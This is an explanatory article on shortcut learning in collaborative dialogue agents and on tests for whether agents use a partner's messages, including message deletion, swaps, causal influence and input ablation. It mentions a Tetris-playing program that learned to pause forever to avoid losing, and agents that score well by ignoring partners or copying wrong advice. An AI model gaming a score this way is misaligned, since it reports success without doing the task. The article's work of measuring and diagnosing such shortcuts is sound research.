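# Shortcut learning in collaborative dialogue agents and how to test for it

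## What it means to succeed without using a partner's messages

Collaborative dialogue agents are programs that exchange messages with a partner to reach a shared goal. The partner may be a person or another program, and the messages may be ordinary English or symbols that the programs learned to use during training. Researchers usually judge these agents by the share of tasks the pair completes or the reward it collects.

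Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to score well by some means other than the ability the score was supposed to measure. In collaborative dialogue, that ability is using what a partner communicates. An outcome score alone can't show whether an agent did this, because the agent may instead have read the answer off a picture it received alongside the messages, or collected points from a scoring rule that rewards doing nothing.

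### Tasks that are supposed to require talk

In a collaborative dialogue task, two or more agents exchange messages while pursuing a goal that someone can check. Most research on such dialogue uses games, as *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (2025) notes, because a game gives the players a reason to talk. One example is MutualFriends, the game in *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017). Two agents each have a private list of friends with attributes such as name and school. One friend appears on both lists, and the pair succeeds when both agents select that friend.

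Talk is useful in MutualFriends because each agent knows something relevant that the other does not (information asymmetry). *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a nearly minimal example. One agent knows which connector a customer ordered, another knows which connector arrived, and neither can tell alone whether the order was right. They can settle the question by exchanging the connector types, but exchanging opinions about whether the types match may not be enough. If the two connectors are drawn independently from two equally likely types, each agent's honest estimate of a match is 50% whatever it has seen, so exchanging estimates tells neither agent anything new. An agent loses nothing by ignoring such a message, and the problem is with the message rather than the agent.

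Asymmetry can also be partial, as in the OneCommon game, which *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue* (2021) describes. Each player sees seven dots of varying size and shade. Between four and six of the dots appear in both views, but neither player knows which, and the pair wins if both select the same dot. Two players who pick at random will match in 8% to 12% of games. If both instead follow the rule "pick the largest dot you can see", they match whenever the largest dot across the two views is shared. Assuming size is unrelated to position, that happens in four games out of ten when four dots are shared and in six out of eight when six are. A pair that never exchanges a word could therefore win 40% to 75% of its games, and a researcher who compared that with random picking would wrongly credit the dialogue for the difference.

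### Learned shortcuts and tasks that need no talk

The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper's toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify by position instead of shape. A test set made in the same way could not reveal this, because position still gave the right answer. When position no longer predicted the object, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

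Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunity in the data (in this example, the positions) from the rule the network learns from it. The opportunity can also be in the scoring. They mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game, which kept it from ever losing.

For dialogue agents, it is important to separate a task that allows a shortcut from an agent that has learned one, because many current agents are large language models that are given a written prompt and no training on the task. Such a model can't have learned a shortcut from the task. If two prompted models do as well with the message channel closed as with it open, the result shows that the task can be completed without communication. If a network does the same after many thousands of training episodes, the result shows this too, but the network may also have come to rely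 on the easy input early in training and never learned to read messages.

Researchers can distinguish an agent that has learned a shortcut from one that simply didn't need its partner by making the easy input unreliable without retraining the agent. An agent that has learned the shortcut keeps using that input and fails, while one that didn't need its partner can start using the messages if it has some way to notice that it should. A task that doesn't require communication needs to be redesigned, and if the agent has learned a shortcut, it also needs to be retrained. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a language model may have been trained earlier on similar tasks and may carry over habits from them.

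Geirhos and colleagues also propose, adapting a maxim from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result. This seems like the right burden of proof, but it is not evidence that a given agent ignores its partner, which still has to be tested.

### Signalling and listening

A pair of agents can fail to communicate on either the sending side or the receiving side. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster et al., 2019) gave the two sides the names that most later work uses.

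Positive signalling means that a sender's messages carry information about what it observes or intends to do. Formally, the sequence of messages is statistically dependent on the sequence of observations or on the sequence of actions. Positive listening means that a receiver's beliefs or actions change because of the messages it gets. Write π(o, m) for the receiver's behaviour when it observes o and receives message m, and **0** for a blank message. The receiver listens if there is some message m for which

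‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where the distance is between the courses of events that the two behaviours would lead to.

Neither signalling nor listening implies the other. A sender can describe its surroundings perfectly to a receiver that ignores its messages, and a receiver can act on messages that carry no information. A few sensible-looking transcripts are therefore evidence of signalling but not of listening. As Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, the receiver could be ignoring the messages however informative they are.

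Lowe and colleagues admit that both definitions are very loose and that most agents with a channel will satisfy them to some degree. To measure that degree, they propose the causal influence of communication, which is how much a receiver's next action changes when the experimenter sets the message. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tighten the definition by counting how many alternative messages would have led the receiver to act differently. An agent that turns left whenever any message arrives and turns right in silence satisfies the inequality above without using the message's content. Their count gives it a sensitivity of one, because silence is the only alternative that changes its action.

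### Three agents in four rooms

An invented example shows what the usual tests measure. An agent has to find a target that is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. It sees a cue, such as an open door, that marks the right room in 85% of episodes and otherwise marks one of the other three at random. It also gets a message from a partner who knows the right room and always names it.

Agent A relies on the cue and ignores the message. Agents B and C rely on the message, but if none arrives, B uses the cue and C guesses.

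| Success rate | Agent A (cue only) | Agent B (message, then cue) | Agent C (message, then guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal play | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages deleted | 85% | 85% | 25% |
| Messages swapped at random | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| Only episodes where the cue is wrong | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cue removed (A then guesses) | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Message deletion removes or blanks the messages for an agent that normally receives them. It leaves A's score unchanged, lowers B's by 15 points and lowers C's by 75. B and C respond identically to every message they receive, so their drops differ only because of what they do without one. Deletion therefore measures the part of the message's contribution that the agent cannot replace from other sources, and even an agent that obeys its partner every time may show only a small drop.

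A message swap replaces the message with a well-formed one from another episode. A message from a random other episode names the right room one time in four, so B and C both fall to 25% while A stays at 85%. The change measures how much each agent relies on the message. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) provides the statistical basis for this test. It measures a fixed model's reliance on one variable by switching that variable's values between independent observations, then comparing the model's expected loss after the switch with its ordinary loss, as a ratio or a difference. The error rate rises from 0 to 75% for B and C, and the difference for A is zero.

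The switch makes the variable useless for predicting the outcome but leaves the overall distribution of its values unchanged. Deletion changes that distribution, so it can mislead. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unusual inputs, so a network that has never seen a blank message may fail on one even if the messages never gave it useful information. A swap avoids blank messages but can understate how much a language model normally relies on its partner. If the borrowed message mentions a red sofa and the current episode has no sofa, the model may notice the mismatch and discard the message.

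Fisher and colleagues describe conditional importance, the reliance on information in a variable that the other inputs do not contain. In the four rooms, this can be measured with a milder test that swaps messages only between episodes with the same cue. The swapped message is then right with probability 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73, so B and C drop by 27 points instead of 75. The other 48 points of the drop in the ordinary swap reflect information that the cue would have supplied anyway.

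A researcher can fill in the row for misleading cues without any intervention, by selecting the 15% of episodes in which cue and message disagree. On those episodes, A scores 0% and B scores 100%. Geirhos and colleagues list tests of this kind for vision, which use images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. However, a dataset with a very reliable cue contains few episodes in which cue and message disagree, and one with a perfect cue contains none.

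### Playing without a channel, and changing the other inputs

The no-message baseline is the score of agents that play the whole task without a message channel. In the four rooms, an agent that trains without messages will learn the cue and reach 85%, so the channel adds 15 points. It adds the same amount for C, even though deleting messages lowered C's score by 75 points. To compare reward with and without communication, Lowe and colleagues recommend training agents from scratch without a channel rather than closing the channel at test time.

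However, this baseline measures something different from the swap. Fisher and colleagues observe that the result of retraining without a variable depends on two models, so it measures how necessary the variable is but doesn't establish how much either model relies on it. If the cue were always right, the baseline would rise to 100% and the channel would appear worthless, even though agent B still obeyed every message and a random swap still reduced its score to 25%. Lowe and colleagues mention a related case, in which agents without a channel do equally well because they have learned a convention, such as the largest-dot rule. Lazaridou and Baroni raise the opposite concern, that a channel adds capacity to a network, which may help it learn even if the agents don't communicate. An experimenter can guard against this by keeping the channel in the baseline agents and filling it with random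 symbols during training.

Input ablation is the broader technique of removing one kind of input, such as dialogue or images, and training or testing the model again. Geirhos and colleagues cite models that answered questions about a film without access to the film. In the four-room example, removing the cue lowers A's accuracy to chance and doesn't affect B or C, which shows that A was using the cue. Swapping the messages alone would have shown only that A was not using them.

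An order shuffle keeps the words or turns of a dialogue but changes their order. "The study, not the kitchen" and "the kitchen, not the study" contain the same words but send a listener to different rooms. If an agent scores as well after the shuffle, it may well be using the dialogue, but only as a bag of words. Agents may also communicate without relying on the words at all. Lazaridou and Baroni report experiments in which agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of what the turns contained. Neither reordering the turns nor swapping two dialogues of equal length changes that number, so neither test would detect this.

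### Messages that change answers without raising the score

A language model may improve its answer without a partner if it gets a second look at the question, so a no-message baseline for language-model agents also has to control for that second look. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched control. Several copies of a model answer a question independently, then each revises its answer after seeing either a partner's full reasoning or nothing new. The question, the copy's own first answer and the opportunity to revise are the same in both conditions.

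On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the overall accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B came out at an estimated 70.3% without a message and 70.9% with one. Going by those figures, the partner's reasoning hardly mattered. But when a model had started out wrong and its partner right, it corrected itself in 7% of cases without a message and in 80% with one. When it had started out right and its partner wrong, it kept the right answer in 98% of cases without a message and in 42% with one. The models were listening a great deal, and the corrections and the damage nearly cancelled out. (The accuracy figures rest on assumptions about revisions that the researchers did not run. The correction and preservation rates do not.)

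*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a test similar to the swap but harsher. It holds the receiving agent's task and evidence fixed and provides no message, the original message, or a message with the opposite conclusion. In the four rooms, a message that always named a wrong room would lower the scores of B and C to 0%. The language models followed incorrect messages less consistently. Where the receiver would have answered correctly by itself, an incorrect message changed its answer in up to 32% of cases. In 94% of the harmful cases that the researchers audited, the receiver had copied the sender's specific wrong answer. A pair can therefore score below its no-message baseline because the receiver uses its partner's messages.

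## Trained agents that send messages but do not listen

Small agents trained from scratch can learn to ignore their partner's messages, which is the opposite problem from a language model that copies its partner's wrong answer. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents whose messages carried information about what the sender was about to do, but the receivers almost never acted on it. Pairs trained with random symbols in place of their partner's messages earned the same reward.

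### Matrix communication games

In a matrix game, each player picks an action, and each has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of actions. Lowe and colleagues added a message channel. At the start of a round, both agents see both payoff tables. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol. The other sees it and replies with its own symbol, and then both act at the same time. Messages affect the reward only if they change an agent's action. The games have two, four or eight actions per player, with four, six or ten symbols respectively, so an agent always has enough symbols to announce its action.

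The two agents have separate payoffs and their interests only partly overlap, so this is not quite a collaborative dialogue task. Talking can still help them coordinate. In Battle of the Sexes, a classic matrix game, two people would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If one of them announced where they were going, the other would know where to meet them.

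Each agent is a small neural network that takes the payoffs and messages as input. Separate output layers for the action and the message share the same final hidden layer. The agents learn by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it yields more reward than the network predicted. The same reward trains both the actions and the messages. The experimenters trained the agents for 250,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds.

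When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. In Battle of the Sexes they earned an average of 1.5, which is what a pair earns if both agents always go to the same place, but their messages had no relation to their actions. They had adapted to each other during training. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round to make the partner harder to predict. With random payoffs, the messages came to reflect the sender's next action.

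### Measuring signalling and listening

Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action. It is a measure of positive signalling:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a. The formula gives the mutual information between message and action, which is zero when they are unrelated. Using natural logarithms, the maximum for two equally likely actions is 0.69 nats. The agents in the two-action games scored about 0.20. For comparison, a sender with two symbols that picked the one matching its action 80% of the time would score 0.19. Random messages scored 0.001.

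Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, but a is now the partner's action. Researchers introduced this metric to detect positive listening, but Lowe and colleagues show how it can miss such listening. Suppose the payoffs are random each round and agent 1 always truthfully announces its action. Agent 2 listens and picks the best response, which depends on that round's payoffs. Over many rounds, agent 2 takes both of its actions equally often after any given message, so instantaneous coordination is zero even though agent 2 uses every message.

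Instantaneous coordination can also be positive for an agent that does not listen. Agent A in the four-room example follows a cue and ignores its partner, but the cue and the partner's message usually indicate the same room, so A scores 1.15 bits out of a possible 2. Lowe and colleagues list a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but it is not sufficient when, as here, something else drives both the message and the action.

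The causal influence of communication avoids both problems because the experimenter sets the message. She holds the receiver's observation o fixed, feeds in each possible message in turn, and records the probability π(a | o, m) of each action. The joint probability for that one game is

p(a, m) = π(a | o, m) p(m),

where p(m) is the weight of each message. She puts this into the formula for speaker consistency, then averages the result over many games. The observation doesn't vary within a game, so a shared cue can't create a spurious relationship.

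Agent A takes the same action after all four messages, so p(a, m) equals p(a) p(m), every logarithm is zero, and the causal influence is 0 bits. Agent B goes to whichever room the message names. If the four messages have equal weight, p(a, m) is 1/4 when the action matches the message and 0 otherwise, while p(a) and p(m) are both 1/4. B's causal influence is therefore log₂ [ (1/4) / (1/16) ] = 2 bits. Agent C's is also 2 bits, although C lost 75 points when messages were deleted and B lost only 15.

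B's score of 2 bits depends on weighting the messages equally. Lowe and colleagues' algorithm weights each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that game. In the four-room game, the partner always names the right room, so one message would have a weight of 1 and the others 0, and the formula would give 0 bits for B as well. With a predictable sender, the experimenter needs to choose the weights herself.

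Lowe and colleagues found almost no causal influence in the trained agents. The formula has a minimum of zero, but their published values for four symbols have a minimum of 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. This equals 2 bits, but here it means no influence. The average in two-action games was 1.408, and 89% of these games had values within 2% of the minimum. That share rose to 98% with four actions and 99.9% with eight.

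### How a message can be informative by accident

If the agents weren't listening, it seems odd that the senders learned to signal at all. Lowe and colleagues trace the signal to the shape of the network:

1. To earn a reward, the network has to choose different actions for different payoffs.
2. The action layer can only draw straight boundaries through the final hidden layer. Training therefore arranges the hidden layer so that payoffs calling for one action lie apart from payoffs calling for another.
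3. The message layer reads the same hidden layer and also draws straight boundaries. Even with random weights, its boundaries will tend to run between these groups.
4. Different actions then tend to go with different symbols, and speaker consistency is positive whether or not anyone reads the symbols.

The experimenters tested this explanation by changing the training in three ways. They scrambled the channel, so that each agent received random symbols instead of its partner's messages. They left the message layer untrained. And they gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages.

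| Training condition | Two actions: reward / SC | Four actions: reward / SC | Eight actions: reward / SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.43 / 0.20 | 1.63 / 0.51 | 1.12 / 0.54 |
| Channel scrambled | 1.42 / 0.20 | 1.60 / 0.49 | 1.13 / 0.60 |
| Message layer untrained | 1.39 / 0.17 | 1.65 / 0.43 | 1.07 / 0.69 |
| Separate networks | 1.41 / 0.03 | 1.58 / 0.12 | 1.12 / 0.02 |

Scrambling left both reward and speaker consistency where they were, within the margin of error. No message could have helped anyone in that condition, so the signal can't have arisen because it was useful. An untrained message layer produced nearly as much signal, and separate networks removed most of it. (Lowe and colleagues write that it disappears completely, but with four actions about a quarter remained.)

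It remains to explain why the receivers didn't use the signal available to them. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action, with and without that agent's message. Leaving out the message barely reduced the network's accuracy, because most of the information the message could have added could already be inferred from the payoff tables. The payoffs are the shortcut here, and the agents can use them because both agents see both tables.

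The scrambled condition works as a no-message baseline, since the agents trained in it from the start. It shows that these pairs gained nothing from the channel. An ideal pair might still have gained something, because an announcement could plausibly help in games with several good outcomes. The experimenters also didn't hide the payoffs from trained receivers, so we don't know whether these agents could have used the messages when they needed them.

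### Randomising the channel

One early remedy for agents that can't use unfamiliar messages was to stop them from settling on a fixed code. Cope and Schoots tried this in a teaching game. A teacher and a student see the same series of numbers, and the teacher sends a symbol for each one. The teacher then sends a symbol for a number that only the teacher can see, and the student has to name the number. In one training version, the channel randomly replaces some of the teacher's symbols. In another, it relabels all the symbols differently in each episode. A memorised code no longer works, so the student must learn the code from the demonstrations.

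Both methods were meant to improve the agents' performance with new partners, and they did. I would not expect them to fix the problem in the matrix games, though.

An agent that can predict its partner's action from the payoffs does just as well when the channel relabels the symbols. A round with one message per agent also gives agents no chance to demonstrate what the symbols mean, so relabelling would make the messages useless even to an agent that tried to use them.

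### Language models and their partners' advice

A language model can already read messages, but further training may teach it to disregard them. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, argue that standard training does this. In their set-up, a collaborator agent plays a member of a group solving a problem. An intervention agent follows the discussion and adds questions or suggestions, called interventions.

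They model the exchange as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. The modified version adds a step in which something changes the action before it takes effect. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, give an example in which an intervener suggests turning over an odd-numbered card. The group takes this as an addition to its plan and turns over one card too many. If the intervener says a′ with probability π_I(a′ | s) in state s, and the group turns a′ into a with probability π_C(a | s, a′), then the probability that a takes effect is

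P(a | s) = Σₐ′ π_I(a′ | s) π_C(a | s, a′).

Nath and Krishnaswamy apply this framework to the collaborator. The state s is the dialogue so far, the intervener adds an intervention z, and the collaborator gives a reply a. Their argument concerns preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better. Two common methods are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO). Both produce a policy of the form

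π(a | s, z) ∝ exp(Q(s, z, a) / β),

where β controls how random the choice is and Q is the long-run value of a reply. Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a reply equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. According to Nath and Krishnaswamy, this policy treats z as just another piece of text. It takes no account of the fact that z came from a partner who may be mistaken and who will speak again. They conclude that the policy generally earns less than the best possible collaborator, and cite a 2021 result by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt that ordinary optimal policies can fail when something modifies their actions.

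The argument needs a further assumption about what training optimised for. A collaborator reads the intervention before it replies, and nothing alters the reply afterwards. If the intervener's behaviour is fixed, its next suggestion depends only on the dialogue so far, so we can treat the intervener as part of the environment. An optimal policy for the resulting ordinary decision process is also optimal for working with this partner. The conclusion therefore holds only if training optimised for something else, such as how good a single reply looks to a judge. This is plausible for DPO and IPO, which learn from a fixed set of recorded replies, but then the fault is in the data and the reward. The theorem excludes cases where the reward fully captures the effect of interventions.

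Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't imply that the collaborator ignores its partner, because a policy can also fall short by following bad advice. In Nath and Krishnaswamy's own example, a naive collaborator accepts an irrelevant suggestion that a better collaborator would have rejected.

### The counterfactual penalty

Their remedy, the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), adds a penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. During training, the model scores each of its replies twice. The first prompt contains the dialogue and the intervention. The second contains the same text plus a warning that the intervention "will definitely not improve your performance". Training then maximises

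E[ Σₜ γᵗ Uₜ ] − λ_H KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π_ref(· | s, z) ) − λ_I KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s*, z) ).

U is the task reward at each turn, and γ discounts later turns. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The λ_H term keeps the model close to a reference model trained on example dialogues. The λ_I term, which is new, penalises the model for replying differently when the prompt includes the warning (s*).

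The penalty is based on the idea that a good collaborator judges a suggestion by its content, so a blanket warning shouldn't change its reply. But a model that never reads the suggestions wouldn't change its reply either, so its penalty would be zero. Only the task reward encourages listening, and only when listening raises that reward. This is consistent with the researchers' results on the card task, where a λ_I of 0.2 worked best and values of 0.01 and 1.0 did worse.

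Nath and Krishnaswamy also prove a bound on how far an ICR collaborator can fall short of the best one. The bound shrinks with the penalty, but the proof assumes that the best collaborator would barely react to the warning. They justify this assumption for cases where interventions have little effect on the best course of action. The guarantee is therefore weakest in tasks with real information asymmetry, where the partner's message may determine the right action. In the four rooms, for example, an agent that believed the warning would have good reason to switch from the message to the cue.

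### The card and weights tasks

The researchers tested ICR on two tasks. One is the Wason card selection task, with opening dialogues from DeliData, a collection of human group discussions. A group sees four cards, such as U, S, 8 and 9, and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9, because only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. People often pick the 8, which can't break the rule. The other is the Weights Task, in which three participants use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks.

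In both tasks, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, played the collaborators, and GPT-4o played the intervener. Each method went through 100 dialogues of 15 turns per task. The baselines were:

- behaviour cloning, which imitates dialogues that GPT-4o generated by playing both roles;
- DPO and IPO;
- PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without the new penalty;
- PSO-Intent, which tells the model that the intervention will automatically improve its accuracy.

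The weights score multiplies the share of correct statements by the number of statements, out of a possible 37, that the group agrees on. For the cards, the table gives accuracy and the number of new kinds of solution that came up in the discussion. Nath and Krishnaswamy call this second measure a gain in common ground, though it measures how widely the group explored rather than whether it agreed.

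| Method | Weights, free dialogue | Weights, structured replies | Cards accuracy, free dialogue | Cards accuracy, structured replies | New solutions, free dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.13 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 2.80 |
| IPO | 7.64 | 6.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 2.87 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 2.94 |
| PSO-Intent | 8.09 | 6.35 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 2.73 |
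| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 3.35 |

ICR did best on every measure, by a wide margin on the weights and a smaller one on the cards. In the structured-reply condition, the collaborators could only state their positions in a fixed format, but they still read the intervener's text, so the columns for that condition are not a no-message baseline.

The penalty itself seems to have mattered. When the researchers put the warning into half of the training prompts but left out the penalty, PPO reached only 8.34 on the weights and 0.79 on the cards. Two copies of GPT-4o with no further training, one in each role, scored 15.23 and 0.91, slightly above ICR. However, GPT-4o is a much stronger model and may have seen similar puzzles in its training data.

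Both tasks allow shortcuts. Everyone in the card task sees the same cards, so a good reasoner can solve it alone. The intervener's main advantage is that its prompt describes the usual mistake. In the Weights Task, the blocks have the same weights in every game (10, 10, 20, 30 and 50 grams), and the training reward checks answers against those values, so a collaborator could memorize them.

### Whether the collaborators listened

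The best evidence on this point comes from a test in which Nath and Krishnaswamy removed the interventions from the prompts of ICR collaborators in 50 dialogues per task. The weights score fell from 14.06 in the main experiment to 7.23, and card accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.75. ICR collaborators therefore appear to benefit from their partner's interventions, and they don't just recite memorised weights. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt, which still mentioned an intervener but contained no intervention.

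However, the researchers removed the interventions only for ICR, not for DPO, IPO or PPO, so their results can't show that standard training makes a model ignore its partner. A DPO collaborator might lose just as much performance without interventions and be worse at the task overall. Swapping messages for all the methods would have tested the claim more directly.

A companion experiment on interveners gives the theory only weak support. In the conference version of *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained interveners with six methods and had separate copies of GPT-4o play the collaborators. In one condition, the prompt told the collaborators to modify the interventions. If the theory is right that modification undermines standard training, scores should fall in this condition. In the card task, fine-grained accuracy fell for all six methods, often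 only slightly, but coarse-grained accuracy rose for four of them. DPO's fine-grained score fell from 0.831 to 0.794, while its coarse-grained score rose from 0.418 to 0.428. In the Weights Task, common ground increased for four methods and decreased for two. FAAF, which was designed for this kind of intervention, had the best results in the modified condition.

### When ignoring a partner is the right choice

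An agent that disregards its partner isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a collaborator would solve a problem alone with probability q, and a fraction p of its partner's suggestions are sound. It accepts sound suggestions with probability h and unsound ones with probability f. Accepting a sound suggestion always leads to the right answer, and accepting an unsound one always leads to a wrong answer. If the quality of the advice is unrelated to whether the collaborator would have been right anyway, listening changes its success rate by

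p h (1 − q) − (1 − p) f q.

If a collaborator succeeds 75% of the time alone (q = 0.75) and half of its partner's suggestions are sound, listening helps only if it accepts sound suggestions more than three times as often as unsound ones. A collaborator that can't tell them apart should therefore ignore its partner. If 80% of the suggestions are sound, even accepting all of them raises the success rate from 75% to 80%.

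Some interventions in the experiments were bad. In one card dialogue, an ICR group had begun to favour T, a consonant that has no bearing on the rule. The intervener asked how they would verify T but did not question the choice, and all three collaborators settled on E, T and 2. One of them had started with the correct answer, E and 5.

Nath and Krishnaswamy also replaced GPT-4o with an untrained Llama 3 8B as the intervener. ICR collaborators then scored 8.45 on the weights and 0.80 on the cards, worse than with GPT-4o but better than with no interventions. One would expect this if weaker advice is less useful but still worth hearing. The researchers didn't report how many of either intervener's suggestions were sound, or how often the collaborators accepted sound and unsound ones, so one can't tell from the scores whether a gain came from better judgement or better advice.

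## An image-guessing game in which the caption was enough

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur et al., 2017) describes a game that, unlike the card task, seems to require a partner. One agent sees a photograph, and the other asks questions to identify it. But both agents also get a one-sentence caption, and the original questioners did almost as well from the caption alone as after ten questions.

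### The game and its score

The game is now known as GuessWhich. The answerer, A-Bot, sees a photograph of an everyday scene. The questioner, Q-Bot, gets only the caption, which might mention two zebras walking around a zoo. Q-Bot asks ten questions in English without seeing the candidate photographs, then ranks all 9,628 of them. The ranking depends on Q-Bot's prediction of the feature vector of A-Bot's photograph, a list of 4,096 numbers that an image-recognition network computes from a picture. The candidates closest to the prediction rank highest.

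Both bots are small neural networks. They first learned to imitate VisDial, a collection of conversations in which one crowd worker asked another about a picture that only the second could see. The experimenters then trained some pairs further with reinforcement learning. If y is the true feature vector, ŷₜ is Q-Bot's prediction after t answers and d is the distance between two vectors, the reward for round t is

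rₜ = d(ŷₜ₋₁, y) − d(ŷₜ, y).

Over ten rounds, the middle terms cancel and leave d(ŷ₀, y) − d(ŷ₁₀, y), so a pair earns reward only for what the dialogue adds to the caption. Training can still encourage a shortcut, because it also adjusts the guessing part of Q-Bot directly to bring its predictions closer to the true vector, and better use of the caption is one way to do that.

Researchers score the game by mean percentile rank (MPR):

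MPR = 100 × (1 − mean rank / 9,628).

A random ranking has an MPR of about 50. One point is worth about 96 places, so an MPR of 95 means that the right photograph came 481st on average. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Testoni, Shekhar and colleagues (2019) argue that this measure is too coarse to compare models, because the games vary so much in difficulty. Their own questioner, ReCap, put the right photograph in the top 100 in half the games, although its mean rank was over 400. In 126 games it did worse than chance, often because the caption was wrong or contained a word the model didn't know. Those games alone lowered its MPR by at least 0.65 points, more than the gap between some models.

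### Scores before the first question

Testoni and colleagues compared several questioners twice, before the first question and after the tenth answer. Q-Bot-SL was trained only to imitate human conversations, while Q-Bot-RL was also trained with reinforcement learning. AQM+, from a different group, calculates which question would be most useful, and was tested in two versions described below. The scores come from small networks from 2017 to 2019, so they don't show what current models could do.

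| Questioner | MPR before any question | MPR after ten questions | Mean rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Bot-SL | 89.11 | 91.19 | 1,048 → 848 |
| Q-Bot-RL | 95.72 | 94.19 (or 95.43) | 412 → 559 (or 440) |
| ReCap | 89.38 | 95.54 | 1,022 → 429 |
| AQM+/indA | 88.50 | 94.64 | 1,107 → 516 |
| AQM+/depA | 88.50 | 97.45 | 1,107 → 246 |

The paper gives two different final scores for Q-Bot-RL on machine-written captions. Its comparison table gives 94.19, but a second table gives 95.43 and lists 94.19 as the score for captions written by people, so the comparison table probably contains a copying error. If so, Q-Bot-RL lost 0.29 points over the dialogue rather than 1.53, and ReCap beat it by 0.11 points rather than the 1.35 that Testoni and colleagues report.

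On either figure, Q-Bot-RL did slightly worse after ten answers than before the first. It was already 6.6 points ahead of Q-Bot-SL before the first question, so its advantage was in reading captions. Because it also finished well ahead, anyone who looked only at the final scores would wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had taught the bots to hold a better conversation.

The round-by-round scores in the original experiments already showed signs of a problem. Das and colleagues found that every version improved until the second or third round, after which all but the fully trained reinforcement-learning pair got worse. They blamed repetition, which is common in the transcripts. Testoni and colleagues found that both Q-Bots repeated at least one question word for word in every game, compared with 42% of games for ReCap and 1% for people. In one game about a living room, Q-Bot-RL asked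 whether there were any people and then asked nine times whether it was sunny.

Bad questions can't be the whole explanation, though. When Testoni and colleagues gave ReCap the human conversations from VisDial instead of its own, its score still barely rose after the third round. (The crowd workers were chatting about the picture and never had to pick it out of a line-up, so their questions may not have been the best ones for this purpose.)

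In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models* (2017), Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues tested more directly whether the answers mattered. They rebuilt the imitation-trained bots and replaced the words in one input at a time with random ones. They ranked about 40,000 pictures instead of 9,628, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those above.

| What the experimenters randomised | MPR after round 1 | MPR after round 10 |
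|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Answers | 93.0 | 91.7 |
| Questions | 92.5 | 89.6 |
| Caption | 50.0 | 52.5 |

Random answers lowered Q-Bot's score by less than one point, even though such unfamiliar input might have disrupted the network for other reasons. Swapping "yes" and "no" changed the score by at most 0.3 points, although these answers made up 45% of the replies in the test data. Without a usable caption, Q-Bot started at chance and gained only 2.5 points over ten rounds. That drop probably exaggerates the caption's importance, because both bots received the scrambled caption and it would have disrupted the questions too. The random-answer test does not have this problem, and its small effect shows that this Q-Bot hardly used the answers it received.

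### A guesser that failed to learn

Testoni and colleagues also tried an input ablation in which they retrained ReCap's guessing part on one kind of text at a time. The result seems to contradict everything above:

| Training and test input | MPR |
|---|---|
| Caption only | 49.99 |
| Dialogue only | 49.99 |
| Caption and dialogue | 94.92 |
| Caption only, with pretrained sentence features | 96.90 |

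The fourth row shows that the caption is enough without the dialogue, although the first three rows suggest that the guesser needs both. For the fourth test, the researchers represented the caption with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that others had already trained on a large amount of text. With this change, a guesser that never saw any dialogue outscored the full ReCap model, which reached 95.65 on the same human-written captions.

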